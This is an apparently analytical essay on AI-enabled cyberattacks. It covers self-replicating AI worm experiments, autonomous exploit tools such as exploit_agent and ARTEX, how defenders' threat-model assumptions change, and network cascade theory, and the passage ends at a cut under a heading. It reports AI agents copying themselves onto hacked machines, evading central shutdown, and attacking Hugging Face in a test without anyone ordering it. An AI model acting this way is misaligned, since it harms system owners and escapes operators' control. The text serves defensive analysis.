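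The fixed supply of computing power may explain this. To run 15 experiments at once, the researchers served the model from a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which let each experiment process about ten requests at a time. New copies therefore added agents without adding computing power. That would tend to produce steady growth instead of accelerating growth, though Guan and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and the small network may account for some of it.

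The shared pool also weakens the claim that the worm has no central point for defenders to shut down. In these runs, copies passed their requests back along the chain of infection to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. Switching off that machine would have cut off every copy's access to the model. The design lets copies use models on other infected machines, but the main runs didn't test a worm that depended on those models.

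Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could install its model on a machine with a GPU. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for an ordinary copy that used a model elsewhere. The researchers gave the worm full control of each machine beforehand, so these figures don't measure how hard it is to break in.

The main experiment also didn't test a fixed worm with a large collection of exploits on the same network. That comparison would be useful because many of the planted flaws were well known. The paper was still awaiting peer review when it appeared. The researchers withheld the model's name and much of the design to avoid helping criminals, and were arranging for vetted researchers to request access. This precaution is sensible but makes the results harder to check, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

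### Other experiments with self-copying models

The closest thing to a second test came a month earlier from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. Unlike the worm in the main Toronto runs, a successful copy of an open model ran on the hacked server itself.

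Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, excluding runs in which it refused the task. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 and refused in another 77. Its refusals therefore prevented copying more often than its lack of skill did, although attackers can often remove the tendency to refuse from a model they run themselves. When the researchers gave a successful copy a new target, the larger model's success rate fell to 9%, and then to 6% at the next step.

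In a separate demonstration, the smaller model started in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy had only one target, so R could not have exceeded 1. At the smaller model's success rate of one in three, each copy would need more than three such targets for the outbreak to grow. The targets were also easy. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agent had the flaw's location in advance.

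In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in October on experiments at Anthropic with much cheaper hardware. They argue that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, with the number of copies doubling over days. A model with 9 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order.

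In the test of the whole sequence, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that it wasn't copying itself. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. The only models that could replicate were too big for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but the test was simplified, with the way into each device deliberately left open.

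Security specialists disagreed about the announcement. In Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, finds it worrying despite the controlled conditions, because there may be no single place to shut down a worm that improvises and runs across many devices.

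Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, accepts that self-replicating models are coming but doubts that this experiment showed one. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he notes that the 2016 worm Mirai already infected many kinds of routers and cameras, although people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. AI might take over that work, which would change the costs for attackers and defenders more than what worms can do. He also expects a real attack to install a small program on most devices, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network, instead of copying a whole model to each one. Copying would then probably succeed more often, but the worm would depend on the machines that had a model.

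### Does stolen computing power make infection free?

Guan and colleagues claim that once their worm is running, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims' machines do the computing. Papernot is slightly more cautious, saying in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that the cost would drop to "nearly zero". The attacker still has to build and test the worm and supply the first computers.

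If he is right, attackers have less reason to be selective. A human intruder has to decide whether a target is worth the time, and a corner coffee shop rarely is. But a worm running on stolen machines could use the coffee shop's computer to attack others. This would raise the number of contacts and the share of machines under attack. Fixed worms also cost almost nothing to spread, but an adaptive worm could cheaply tailor its attack to each machine, which would be new.

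The attacker can use victims' computing power for free, but the supply is limited. A machine needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory to run the Toronto worm's model. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory. But these GPUs are concentrated in cloud companies, research centres and big firms, and the veterinary wholesaler probably has none. On the test network, 5 of the 33 machines stood in for GPU machines, far more than an ordinary office would have.

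In the researchers' set-up, one of the newer GPUs could handle about six requests at a time. Suppose one infected machine in 500 has such a GPU, and every copy of the worm is always waiting for the model. About 83 copies would then share each of the six request slots, so infecting more machines without GPUs would hardly speed up the worm's reasoning. The worm would have to keep finding GPUs to speed up. Machines with GPUs have their own reproduction number, which may be below 1 even while the worm is spreading quickly among ordinary machines.

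Cheap devices don't yet solve this problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues say their worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If an attack took 300 requests of 500 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days to attack one machine, and the attack might still fail.

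Sceptics in Cyprus Mail also argue that models are too big to move efficiently. Air and colleagues' chain is evidence against this for well-connected servers, since the agent copied a 27-billion-parameter model to a server in another country three times in under three hours. The sceptics' argument is stronger for household devices with slow connections and little storage.

Heavy computing also leaves signs that an owner might notice, such as a GPU whose memory is suddenly full, slower jobs, a higher power bill, or a very large file arriving overnight. The Toronto prototype did not try to hide its computing, but nobody was watching for it. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal version could use its control of a machine to hide itself. It could also run the model only at night or use only part of the GPU, but then it would get less computing from each machine and spread more slowly.

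The prototype took about five days to reach half the network, even with computing supplied from outside. That gives defenders more time than they would have against a fast worm that doesn't adapt, though the advantage will shrink as models become more efficient.

A worm could also steal access to a commercial AI service. Guan and colleagues ruled this out for their prototype, but the agent that Symantec found was already looking for other people's AI services to run on. Stolen access would give the worm a much better model and remove the need for a local GPU, but it would also let the provider detect the worm and cut it off.

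Free computing may matter less to attackers than independence from a provider. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, far less than a ransom can bring in, so many criminals could afford to pay for each network they attack. But when a worm runs on a commercial model, the provider can close the account. If it runs on a downloaded model on hundreds of hijacked machines, defenders have to find and clean each one, and a cleaned machine can be reinfected if its owner hasn't fixed the weakness that let the worm in.

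## Which assumptions about attackers no longer hold

A firm can't prepare for every attack, so it prepares for the ones it expects. Its threat model is the set of assumptions it makes about who will attack, with what means, and how fast. The veterinary wholesaler may never have written one down, but it behaves as if it had. It leaves an old server unpatched because it assumes nobody skilled would bother with a firm of thirty people, and it leaves its logs unread over the weekend because it assumes an intruder would need longer than that.

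Agents put pressure on several such assumptions, though not equally.

| Usual assumption | Verdict | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled human directs the attack | Broken for individual steps, weakened for skill | People still choose most aims and set up the tools |
| Attention limits how many targets and routes an attacker tries | Broken for breaking in | Someone still has to make use of the access |
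| Minor targets aren't worth tailored effort | Weakened | Little evidence yet of tailored attacks on small firms |
| There is time to patch after disclosure | Broken for systems exposed to the internet, if "time" means weeks | Sometimes a few days |
| Known signatures identify the attacker | Weakened | Agents have recognisable habits |
| An attack implies someone who intended it | Broken as a general rule | Most known attacks had an operator who wanted them |
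| Attackers rely mainly on familiar weaknesses | Stands | Unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and excessive permissions |

### Who directs the attack

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on attack software it calls exploit_agent. Its analysts found the software on a staging server, a machine for preparing attacks, which the operator had left open to the internet. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google as saying it had never before identified attackers who fully automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

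exploit_agent looks for n-days, flaws that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remain open wherever the owner hasn't installed the patch. A published patch changes the code that contained the flaw, so comparing the old version with the new one shows roughly where the flaw was. exploit_agent does this continuously for popular web applications. Several language models help it work out what the maker fixed and draft an exploit, which it launches without waiting for approval.

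Google's analysts observed the software and its configuration. They also found data stolen from victims, scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing back doors, and another for removing back doors left by rival attackers. The analysts inferred from the traces of victims that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google did not name the operator or say how many organisations the attacks affected. The configuration contained comments in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that these aren't reliable evidence of where the operator came from. More importantly, NDTV notes that Google did not explicitly establish that the data was stolen using an exploit written by exploit_agent. The operator also had ordinary password-guessing scripts, which might account for some of the stolen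 data.

Descriptions of the discovery differ on how much of the attack was automated. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age, in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, that it was the first case her team had identified of an attacker automating the whole process, including unauthorised access to organisations. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* goes further. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system was set up to get from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. The published evidence best supports Costello's wording. Even Google's narrower claim of a first applies only to attackers it has observed, since OpenAI's agents had already found and used zero-days without human direction in July.

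Whatever exploit_agent achieved, its operator chose to let it run without stopping for human approval. The operators of the agent Symantec found made the same choice. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that a person will pause to consider each step of an attack.

The evidence that attackers need less skill comes mainly from ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit whose developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned in November that the kit let attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the kit in October, but copies and a paid edition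 still circulate.

Skill still matters for some operations. Costello thinks well-resourced state groups keep an edge in long, targeted campaigns. TechRadar reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these tools selectively, because the tools are noisy and the models invent details. Skilled groups may not keep their advantage, because AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete has been doubling every few months.

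### Attention and minor targets

Limited time restricts how many victims a human attacker can target and how many dead ends they can explore. In the GTG-1002 campaign, an operator spent up to ten minutes reviewing one target before approving the use of an exploit. At ten minutes each, one person could approve 48 such attacks in an eight-hour day. Without the review, computing power and the supply of vulnerable machines set the limit.

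The campaign against PaperCut, which makes office printing software, suggests how large such attacks can be. In August 2026 attackers used two flaws in its servers that together let an outsider run commands without logging in. According to NDTV, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reported that one attacker had used hundreds of agents, with a DeepSeek model running in OpenAI's Codex harness, and had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker collected credentials from 280 victims, and from 147 of them also obtained secrets belonging to the operating system or the wider company network.

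AI agents have changed preparation and exploration more than the number of victims an attack can reach. They can now build and debug an exploit or search for another route after a failure, as they did at Hugging Face. A large number of victims alone doesn't show that AI has removed the limit on attackers' attention, because WannaCry spread very widely in 2017 without anyone attending to each victim.

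Attacks still require human attention after the break-in. Someone has to decide which stolen files are valuable, or negotiate a ransom. Operators also have to check their agents' output or accept some wasted effort, because language models have given attackers invented details and even targets that don't exist, according to Hindustan Times.

Attackers were assumed to ignore minor targets because an intruder's time costs money. Suppose the wholesaler would pay $10,000 to recover its order database, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting that far. The attack is then worth $500 on average. A human intruder who spends twenty hours on it, valued at $50 an hour, would lose $500 on average. If an agent could make the attempt for $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the attacker would gain $332 on average. The chance of success needed to break even falls from 10% for the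 human to less than 2% for the agent.

That calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the ransom, and AISI's figure comes from a test network. It still shows how a modest target can become profitable without becoming richer or easier to attack. A self-spreading worm that runs on stolen computing power could further lower the cost of an attack.

Real campaigns provide less evidence of tailored attacks on small firms than the arithmetic might suggest. The PaperCut attacker reached hundreds of organisations through the same two flaws, which shows breadth rather than tailoring. Fixed malware has long hit small firms in that way. Symantec's agent had instructions that would allow tailoring, but nobody observed it attacking a victim. For now, the wholesaler has good reason to doubt that its size protects it, but little evidence of how often an agent would tailor an attack to it.

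Small firms can also become victims through a larger one, even if they wouldn't be worth attacking individually. In another ARTEX campaign that the FBI described, attackers used a cloud backup service to get into more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

### The time left to patch

The speeds reported from the PaperCut campaign measure different things, although people often quote them together. Security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day of disclosure, according to Hindustan Times. The large campaign began four days after disclosure. GreyNoise found that the attacker took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first break-in, and that the wider campaign then compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

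The 26-second figure measures how fast the attacker could run a finished exploit against a list of targets. A conventional program could have done that just as quickly. The four-hour figure covers preparation, where AI is more likely to have helped, but nobody has timed the same attacker working without it. Google considers it likely that the attacker used AI to build the exploits and choose targets. Cybersecurity360 stresses that this is an analysts' assessment, and that a fast exploit doesn't prove a model carried out every stage.

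The patch window, the time firms had to install the fix before an attack, is different from any of these speeds. If the fix was available from the day of disclosure, a firm that installed it within three days would have escaped this campaign, however quickly the attacker prepared, but a firm that updated its servers once a month probably would not have.

Defenders sometimes get no head start. In October 2026, someone published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code before the makers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites, released an official fix for a set of flaws. Some machines never get a fix. Hindustan Times reports that most of the refrigeration systems that failed in cyberattacks on French supermarkets that month were older models that no longer received patches, according to their manufacturer, Danfoss.

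Google also publishes broader counts. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the figures for disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities, and Hindustan Times gives the monthly zero-day averages.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | – | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | Flaws made public, whether or not anyone exploited them |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 in the year | 141 in eight months | Disclosed flaws that attackers used, as far as Google knows |
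| Zero-days | About 8 a month on average | About 11 a month on average, with 22 in August | Flaws that attackers used before a patch was public |

More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks. Researchers and software makers also use AI to look for flaws, and a flaw they find and fix first may never help an attacker. Attackers exploited 141 flaws over eight months, compared with more than 10,000 disclosed in August alone.

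The count of exploited vulnerabilities is more informative about attackers. It rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". A rough calculation partly supports that. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month. If all the counts cover the same set of flaws, exploited flaws other than zero-days more than doubled, from about 3.1 to 6.6 a month, while zero-days rose by nearly half. But each group would then account for about half of the total increase, so zero-days would have contributed more than Google's wording suggests.

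August also raises the zero-day average considerably. If the average of 11 a month covers January to August, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4. That is not far above the 8.3 a month (100 in total) that Google counted in the record year before 2025. One exceptional month may or may not be the start of a trend. Google also warns that its zero-day counts may omit some cases and can change as investigators discover past incidents.

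None of these counts shows that AI caused the increases. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. To explain why attackers favour n-days, however, it says only that it is "possible" that AI has made comparing patches easier or more efficient. This explanation is plausible because a model looking for an n-day has far less code to search, and exploit_agent shows that at least one attacker works this way. Estimating how much of the rise this explains would require comparing attackers with and without AI, or flaws that models can and can't easily analyse.

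Defenders can change their patching schedules before the cause is settled. CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, advised organisations in May to fix known, actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. If organisations had met that deadline, the PaperCut attacker would have had very few targets left on the fourth day. A small firm with no one on duty overnight could meet it only through automatic updates, which occasionally break software.

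### The race between attack and response

Once an attacker is inside, patching the way in may no longer help. What matters is whether defenders can contain the attack before it reaches its goal. Measuring every time from the first access, they succeed if

detection time + decision time + response time < attack time

Suppose the wholesaler has hired a security service. An intruder needs 180 minutes to take control of the order system. The service notices the intruder after 60 minutes, then takes 90 minutes to reach a manager who can authorise shutting off the server and another 20 minutes to shut it off. The total is 170 minutes, so the wholesaler stops the attack with 10 minutes to spare.

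Now suppose an agent does the same work in 90 minutes. The wholesaler is 80 minutes too late. Halving the detection time with better monitoring would bring the total down only to 140 minutes, still too slow. But if the manager had agreed in advance that the service could isolate a server on its own judgement, and the decision took 5 minutes, the total would be 85 minutes, which is just fast enough even with the existing monitoring.

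An attacker can also succeed by slowing down. If the agent took six hours to finish its attack but went unnoticed for seven, even a quick decision by the defenders would come too late to stop it. The advantage of speed therefore depends on how much easier it makes the attack to detect.

Several reports suggest that attack times have become short:

- Some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access, according to the FBI's alert. Defenders had less time than that, because the clock started before the break-in.
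- In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker got from a foothold to control of the most powerful account on a company's network within minutes, according to TechRadar.
- ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who broke into a cloud resource, then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

These are individual cases, and investigators are more likely to publicise fast ones, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. None includes a comparison with similar attackers who worked without AI. CERT-In comes closest to offering one. It reports that AI hacking kits cut the time from break-in to damage in attacks on Indian organisations from days to a few hours. That may well be true, but Hindustan Times doesn't say how many cases there were or how the agency chose them.

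Google concludes that defending against such attacks at human speed isn't feasible, as Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports. Google has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes a defence service built on its Gemini models alongside the threat findings. In the wholesaler's case, the decisive change was giving someone permission to act, which doesn't require AI. But when an attacker needs only a few minutes, even a well-prepared person may be too slow, and some response has to be automatic.

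### What a signature can identify

Many security tools look for signatures, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or an address that attackers have used before. An attacker who generates new code for each victim can avoid matching a known fingerprint. Google has identified malware, such as PROMPTFLUX, that uses a language model while running to write scripts and disguise its own code, but described this use of AI as "still nascent".

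Attackers can work without malicious files. Cybersecurity360 describes intruders who stole access to AI services, using valid credentials to create new accounts, raise usage limits and send millions of requests. In some incidents, the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. A tool that looks only for malware could miss the theft because every program involved was legitimate. Suspected North Korean attackers have also named their access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so that their activity would look like that of an ordinary AI tool.

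But agents also leave signs that defenders can detect. According to NDTV, Google found that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", generating recognisable traffic, identifiers and traces in their code. Cybersecurity360 recommends looking for sequences, such as a login from an unusual place followed by a survey of everything the account can reach and then a large transfer of data. Even an agent that rewrites its code for every victim has to take these steps in roughly this order.

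Widely shared hacking kits make it harder for investigators to connect an intrusion to a particular group by its unusual tools or habits, as they sometimes could in the past. Google says that both criminals and suspected Chinese spies use ready-made AI hacking kits. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the FBI, researchers found over 1,600 control panels for one kit, ARTEX, open to the internet in early November. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so two unrelated attackers may be using it with the same inexpensive model, and their attacks could look alike for that reason alone.

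AI has also increased the number of false leads. After the PHP fix in October, people posted hundreds of exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams still had to test them in case one worked.

### Attacks that nobody wanted

Threat models often begin with motive. A bank expects thieves, a defence contractor expects spies, and a veterinary wholesaler might expect neither. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit this approach. Nobody ordered it, and the agents attacked the company because they believed it held something useful for a test, which defenders could not have predicted by listing the company's enemies.

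Knowing an intruder's motive also helps defenders predict what it will do next and whether the threat of punishment might deter it. Prosecution may deter an extortionist, but it isn't obvious how it would deter an AI agent trying to finish a task. It could still influence the company running the agent, which can limit the agent's access and stop it, and is in that sense responsible even if nobody intended the attack.

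Most threat models should still begin with criminals and hostile states. The operators of exploit_agent, ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign all wanted access to other people's systems. Attacks that nobody requested have so far come mainly from exercises run by AI developers and testers, where the agents had cyber tools and sometimes weakened safeguards. A firm that gives agents broad access to its systems has more reason to plan for such attacks than the wholesaler does.

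### Is AI only making attacks faster?

Many practitioners think AI changes the speed and scale of attacks much more than their methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems. CERT-In also found that AI had exploited conventional weaknesses in the incidents it observed. Chester Wisniewski similarly describes agentic ransomware as noisy but fast.

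*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into ordinary intrusions in 2025 and emphasises the human and systemic failures that allow breaches. According to Hindustan Times, Mandiant did not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. This helps correct the more dramatic claims, although the investigations predate exploit_agent, ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign.

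The sceptics are largely right about methods, so defences that remove a weakness work however fast the attacker is. If the wholesaler deletes the password from its backup script, an agent that works a hundred times faster than a person won't find it there. Limiting the backup account's rights also works regardless of the attacker's speed.

Some defences work only because attackers are slow, so the objection is wrong to treat speed as a minor change. A monthly update schedule, an on-call manager who takes an hour to answer and a log that someone reads on Monday can all work well against a slow attacker and fail completely against a faster one who uses the same methods. In the wholesaler example, cutting the attack from 180 minutes to 90 changed the result, even though the attacker used no new techniques.

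The noise that helps defenders today may also diminish. Google expects the tools to become stealthier and need even less human involvement, though the timing is uncertain. Firms that rely on attackers being noisy are therefore making another assumption that may stop being true.

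## When a local failure spreads through connected systems

The argument's fifth premise is that failures spread before anyone contains them. A failure can spread to systems that have no security weakness, though an attacker moving from machine to machine needs one on each. For example, the wholesaler's clinics can overwhelm a competitor that no intruder has breached. This premise has less to do with AI than the other four, and much of the theory behind it comes from physicists and sociologists who studied power grids, fads and nuclear plants.

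### Five servers that share a load

Five identical servers share a website's traffic equally, and each runs at 70% of its capacity. Together they do the work of 3.5 servers at full capacity. If one fails, the other four take over its share and run at 87.5%, and visitors notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to run at 117%, so they fail too and the site goes down. If each server had started at 85%, a single failure would take the site down, because the other four would have to run at 106%.

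In general, n servers that each run at a fraction u of capacity can survive k losses as long as

n × u / (n − k) ≤ 1

| Load on each server | After one loss | After two losses | Losses that bring down the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 83% | 3 |
| 70% | 87.5% | 117% | 2 |
| 85% | 106% | – | 1 |

In every row, the first fault is one server stopping. This either has no effect or causes a complete outage, depending on how busy the other four servers were. The load might be 50% at night and 85% on Monday morning, so the same fault could be harmless at night and take down the whole system on Monday morning. An engineer who examined only the broken server couldn't tell which to expect.

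The outcome also depends on what a server does when it is overloaded. If the last three servers rejected one request in seven instead of crashing, they could keep answering the other six.

### Overload in a network

In most networks, the work of a failed part doesn't spread evenly over the rest. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

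C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare capacity as a share of the normal load. A server at 70% of capacity has an α of about 0.43, and one at 85% has about 0.18. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, some nodes on those routes exceed their capacity and fail as well, and the process repeats until nothing is overloaded.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, removing one heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others when α was 0.2. Removing a node at random usually did little. When every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even when α was 0.05.

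Motter and Lai also used a map of the western United States power grid, with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing one of the nodes with the most links caused no such collapse, so counting links would not have identified the grid's most critical points. Overloads can also appear far from the original fault, as when the loss of one line overloaded distant ones in a simulation of the British grid in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015). An operator watching only the area around the lost line would have missed those overloads.

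These simulations probably exaggerate the danger. They assume that electricity follows the shortest route between two stations, which it doesn't, and that nobody intervenes or repairs anything. Real networks may also have much more spare capacity than the simulations assume. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reports that Kim and Motter found more than 94% of capacity unused in a map of the internet's routers. If that were true of every router, α would be above 15. In Motter and Lai's internet simulation, one targeted loss could disconnect more than a fifth of the network at values of α up to 0.4.

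### When enough neighbours have failed

A clinic with five suppliers can manage without one of them, but may have to close if three stop delivering. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes this kind of spread with a threshold, φ. A node changes state once the share of its neighbours that have changed reaches φ. The effect of one failed neighbour therefore depends on how many others have failed, whereas in the spread of an infection each contact is a separate risk. Watts was mainly interested in people copying one another's decisions, but he placed power grid failures in the same broad class of problems.

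If φ is 0.18, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a node with five neighbours, since one in five is 20%. It isn't enough for a node with six. Watts calls nodes that a single neighbour can bring down vulnerable. A single failure can start a very large cascade only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network, which happens when

Σ k(k−1)ρₖpₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the sum by z gives the average number of new links a failure can spread along for each link it travels, so the condition resembles a reproduction number above 1.

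Extra connections give a failure more ways to spread, but they also make each node less dependent on any one neighbour. Failures in a sparse network stop because there are too few links to carry them further, while most failures in a dense network stop because the neighbours can withstand them. On rare occasions, though, a failure in a dense network can spread very widely. Watts simulated 1,000 starting failures in networks of 1,000 nodes with about six neighbours each. One spread through the whole system, and the rest stayed small. He describes the shock that starts such a cascade as "a priori indistinguishable" from the harmless ones.

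A long record of contained failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It is uncertain how often real systems behave this way, because Watts lacked the data on real cascade sizes to determine which pattern fits which system.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node relies on one partner in the other network. When some power stations fail, the computers they supply stop. This splits the communication network, and any computers cut off from its main part stop too. The stations those computers control then shut down, which cuts off more of the power network, and so on. In a simple example in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*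 (2010), the failure of one station blacks out more than half of the system.

A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a connected main part until about 75% of its nodes have failed. The two dependent networks collapse after losing only 39%, according to Buldyrev and colleagues' formula. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reports that a single network loses its main part gradually, whereas interdependent ones can break down abruptly. With four links per node, about 31% of the nodes in the dependent networks still work just before the critical point, and practically none do just after it.

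With an average of four links per node, both networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model fragment after 39% of nodes fail, which is more than the small fraction the paper says may be enough. A small loss is enough only when the networks are already close to fragmenting. With an average of 2.5 links, losing about 2% of nodes would fragment them. The model also assumes that a node stops as soon as its partner does, so a control centre with a working backup generator would be safer than the model implies.

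### Small failures that interact

In all of these models, a part either works or has failed, but real operators often don't know which. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this uncertainty central to his theory of "normal accidents", first set out in a 1984 book. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, argues that two features together make a system prone to accidents that no one can entirely prevent. One is complex interaction, in which small failures combine in ways that designers and operators didn't foresee. The other is tight coupling, with little slack and no time to pause or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class.

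Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures interacted there, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. All four took place within thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course. An indicator light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was still open. The operators followed their training and made the situation worse.

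Something similar could happen at the wholesaler. Staff might have good backups but be unable to reach them because doing so requires a login system that runs on the server they are trying to restore. An intruder could add to the confusion by altering what the monitoring screens show. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), from a US government health agency, suggests that hospitals are complex and tightly coupled, so they may be especially prone to such problems.

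Perrow's theory is more useful for identifying risky systems than for estimating how often they will fail. He considers accidents of this kind rare and says that ordinary, preventable failures of single components are far more common. Even a serious failure, he argues, usually needs further bad luck to become a catastrophe. After the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had similar potential for disaster, but the other necessary conditions were missing each time. Proponents of the rival high reliability theory put more faith in training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level.

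### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Whether an attack does more harm than an accident of the same size depends partly on how the network is connected. If 100 offices communicate only through one exchange, a random failure at a single site will hit an office 99% of the time and disconnect only that office, but an attacker can choose the exchange and cut off all 100.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared random and targeted removal of nodes in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. In scale-free networks, where most nodes have few links and a few have very many, removing a random 5% of nodes left the average route length between the others unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In networks with more evenly distributed links, there was no substantial difference between random and targeted removal.

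The three physicists also used a map of 6,209 autonomous systems, the separate networks that make up the internet, each run by an organisation such as an internet provider. Removing a random 2.5% had no effect on route lengths, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled them. The internet broke into pieces once about 3% had been removed, starting with the most connected, which is equivalent to disabling roughly 186 organisations' networks at the same time.

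Highly connected nodes, or hubs, protect a single network against random faults because such faults rarely hit them. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node fails.

*The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) objects that engineers don't build networks around such hubs. A router can process only so much traffic, so one with many connections can give each only a little bandwidth, and long-distance cables are expensive. The core of the internet therefore consists of fast routers with few links. The routers with many links are at the edge, where a failure affects only local users. Doyle and colleagues compared two small model networks with the same numbers of links per node, arranged differently.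 The one designed like a real network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the one built around hubs. Even after substantial damage, it carried more than the hub-based network did intact.

This objection is convincing for routers but less decisive against the test by Albert and colleagues, which removed whole organisations' networks instead of single routers. But *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* examined three maps of networks at that level, known as autonomous systems, and found that the distribution of links alone doesn't determine how well a network withstands a cascade.

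Software services may be closer to the hub model than routers are, so the router evidence doesn't rule out that some services are critical. Cable costs don't stop a hundred thousand firms from using the same login service or backup provider, and Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that connections become less constrained in the internet's higher layers.

Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet is much more fragile when components "fail on" (keep running but misbehave, as hijacked machines do) than when they "fail off" (disappear), because traffic goes around missing components. An intruder who controls a component can cause either kind of failure. At the wholesaler, staff would turn to the telephone if the order system went down, but if it quietly changed quantities, sixty clinics could receive the wrong medicines before anyone noticed.

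### What an adaptive attacker could add

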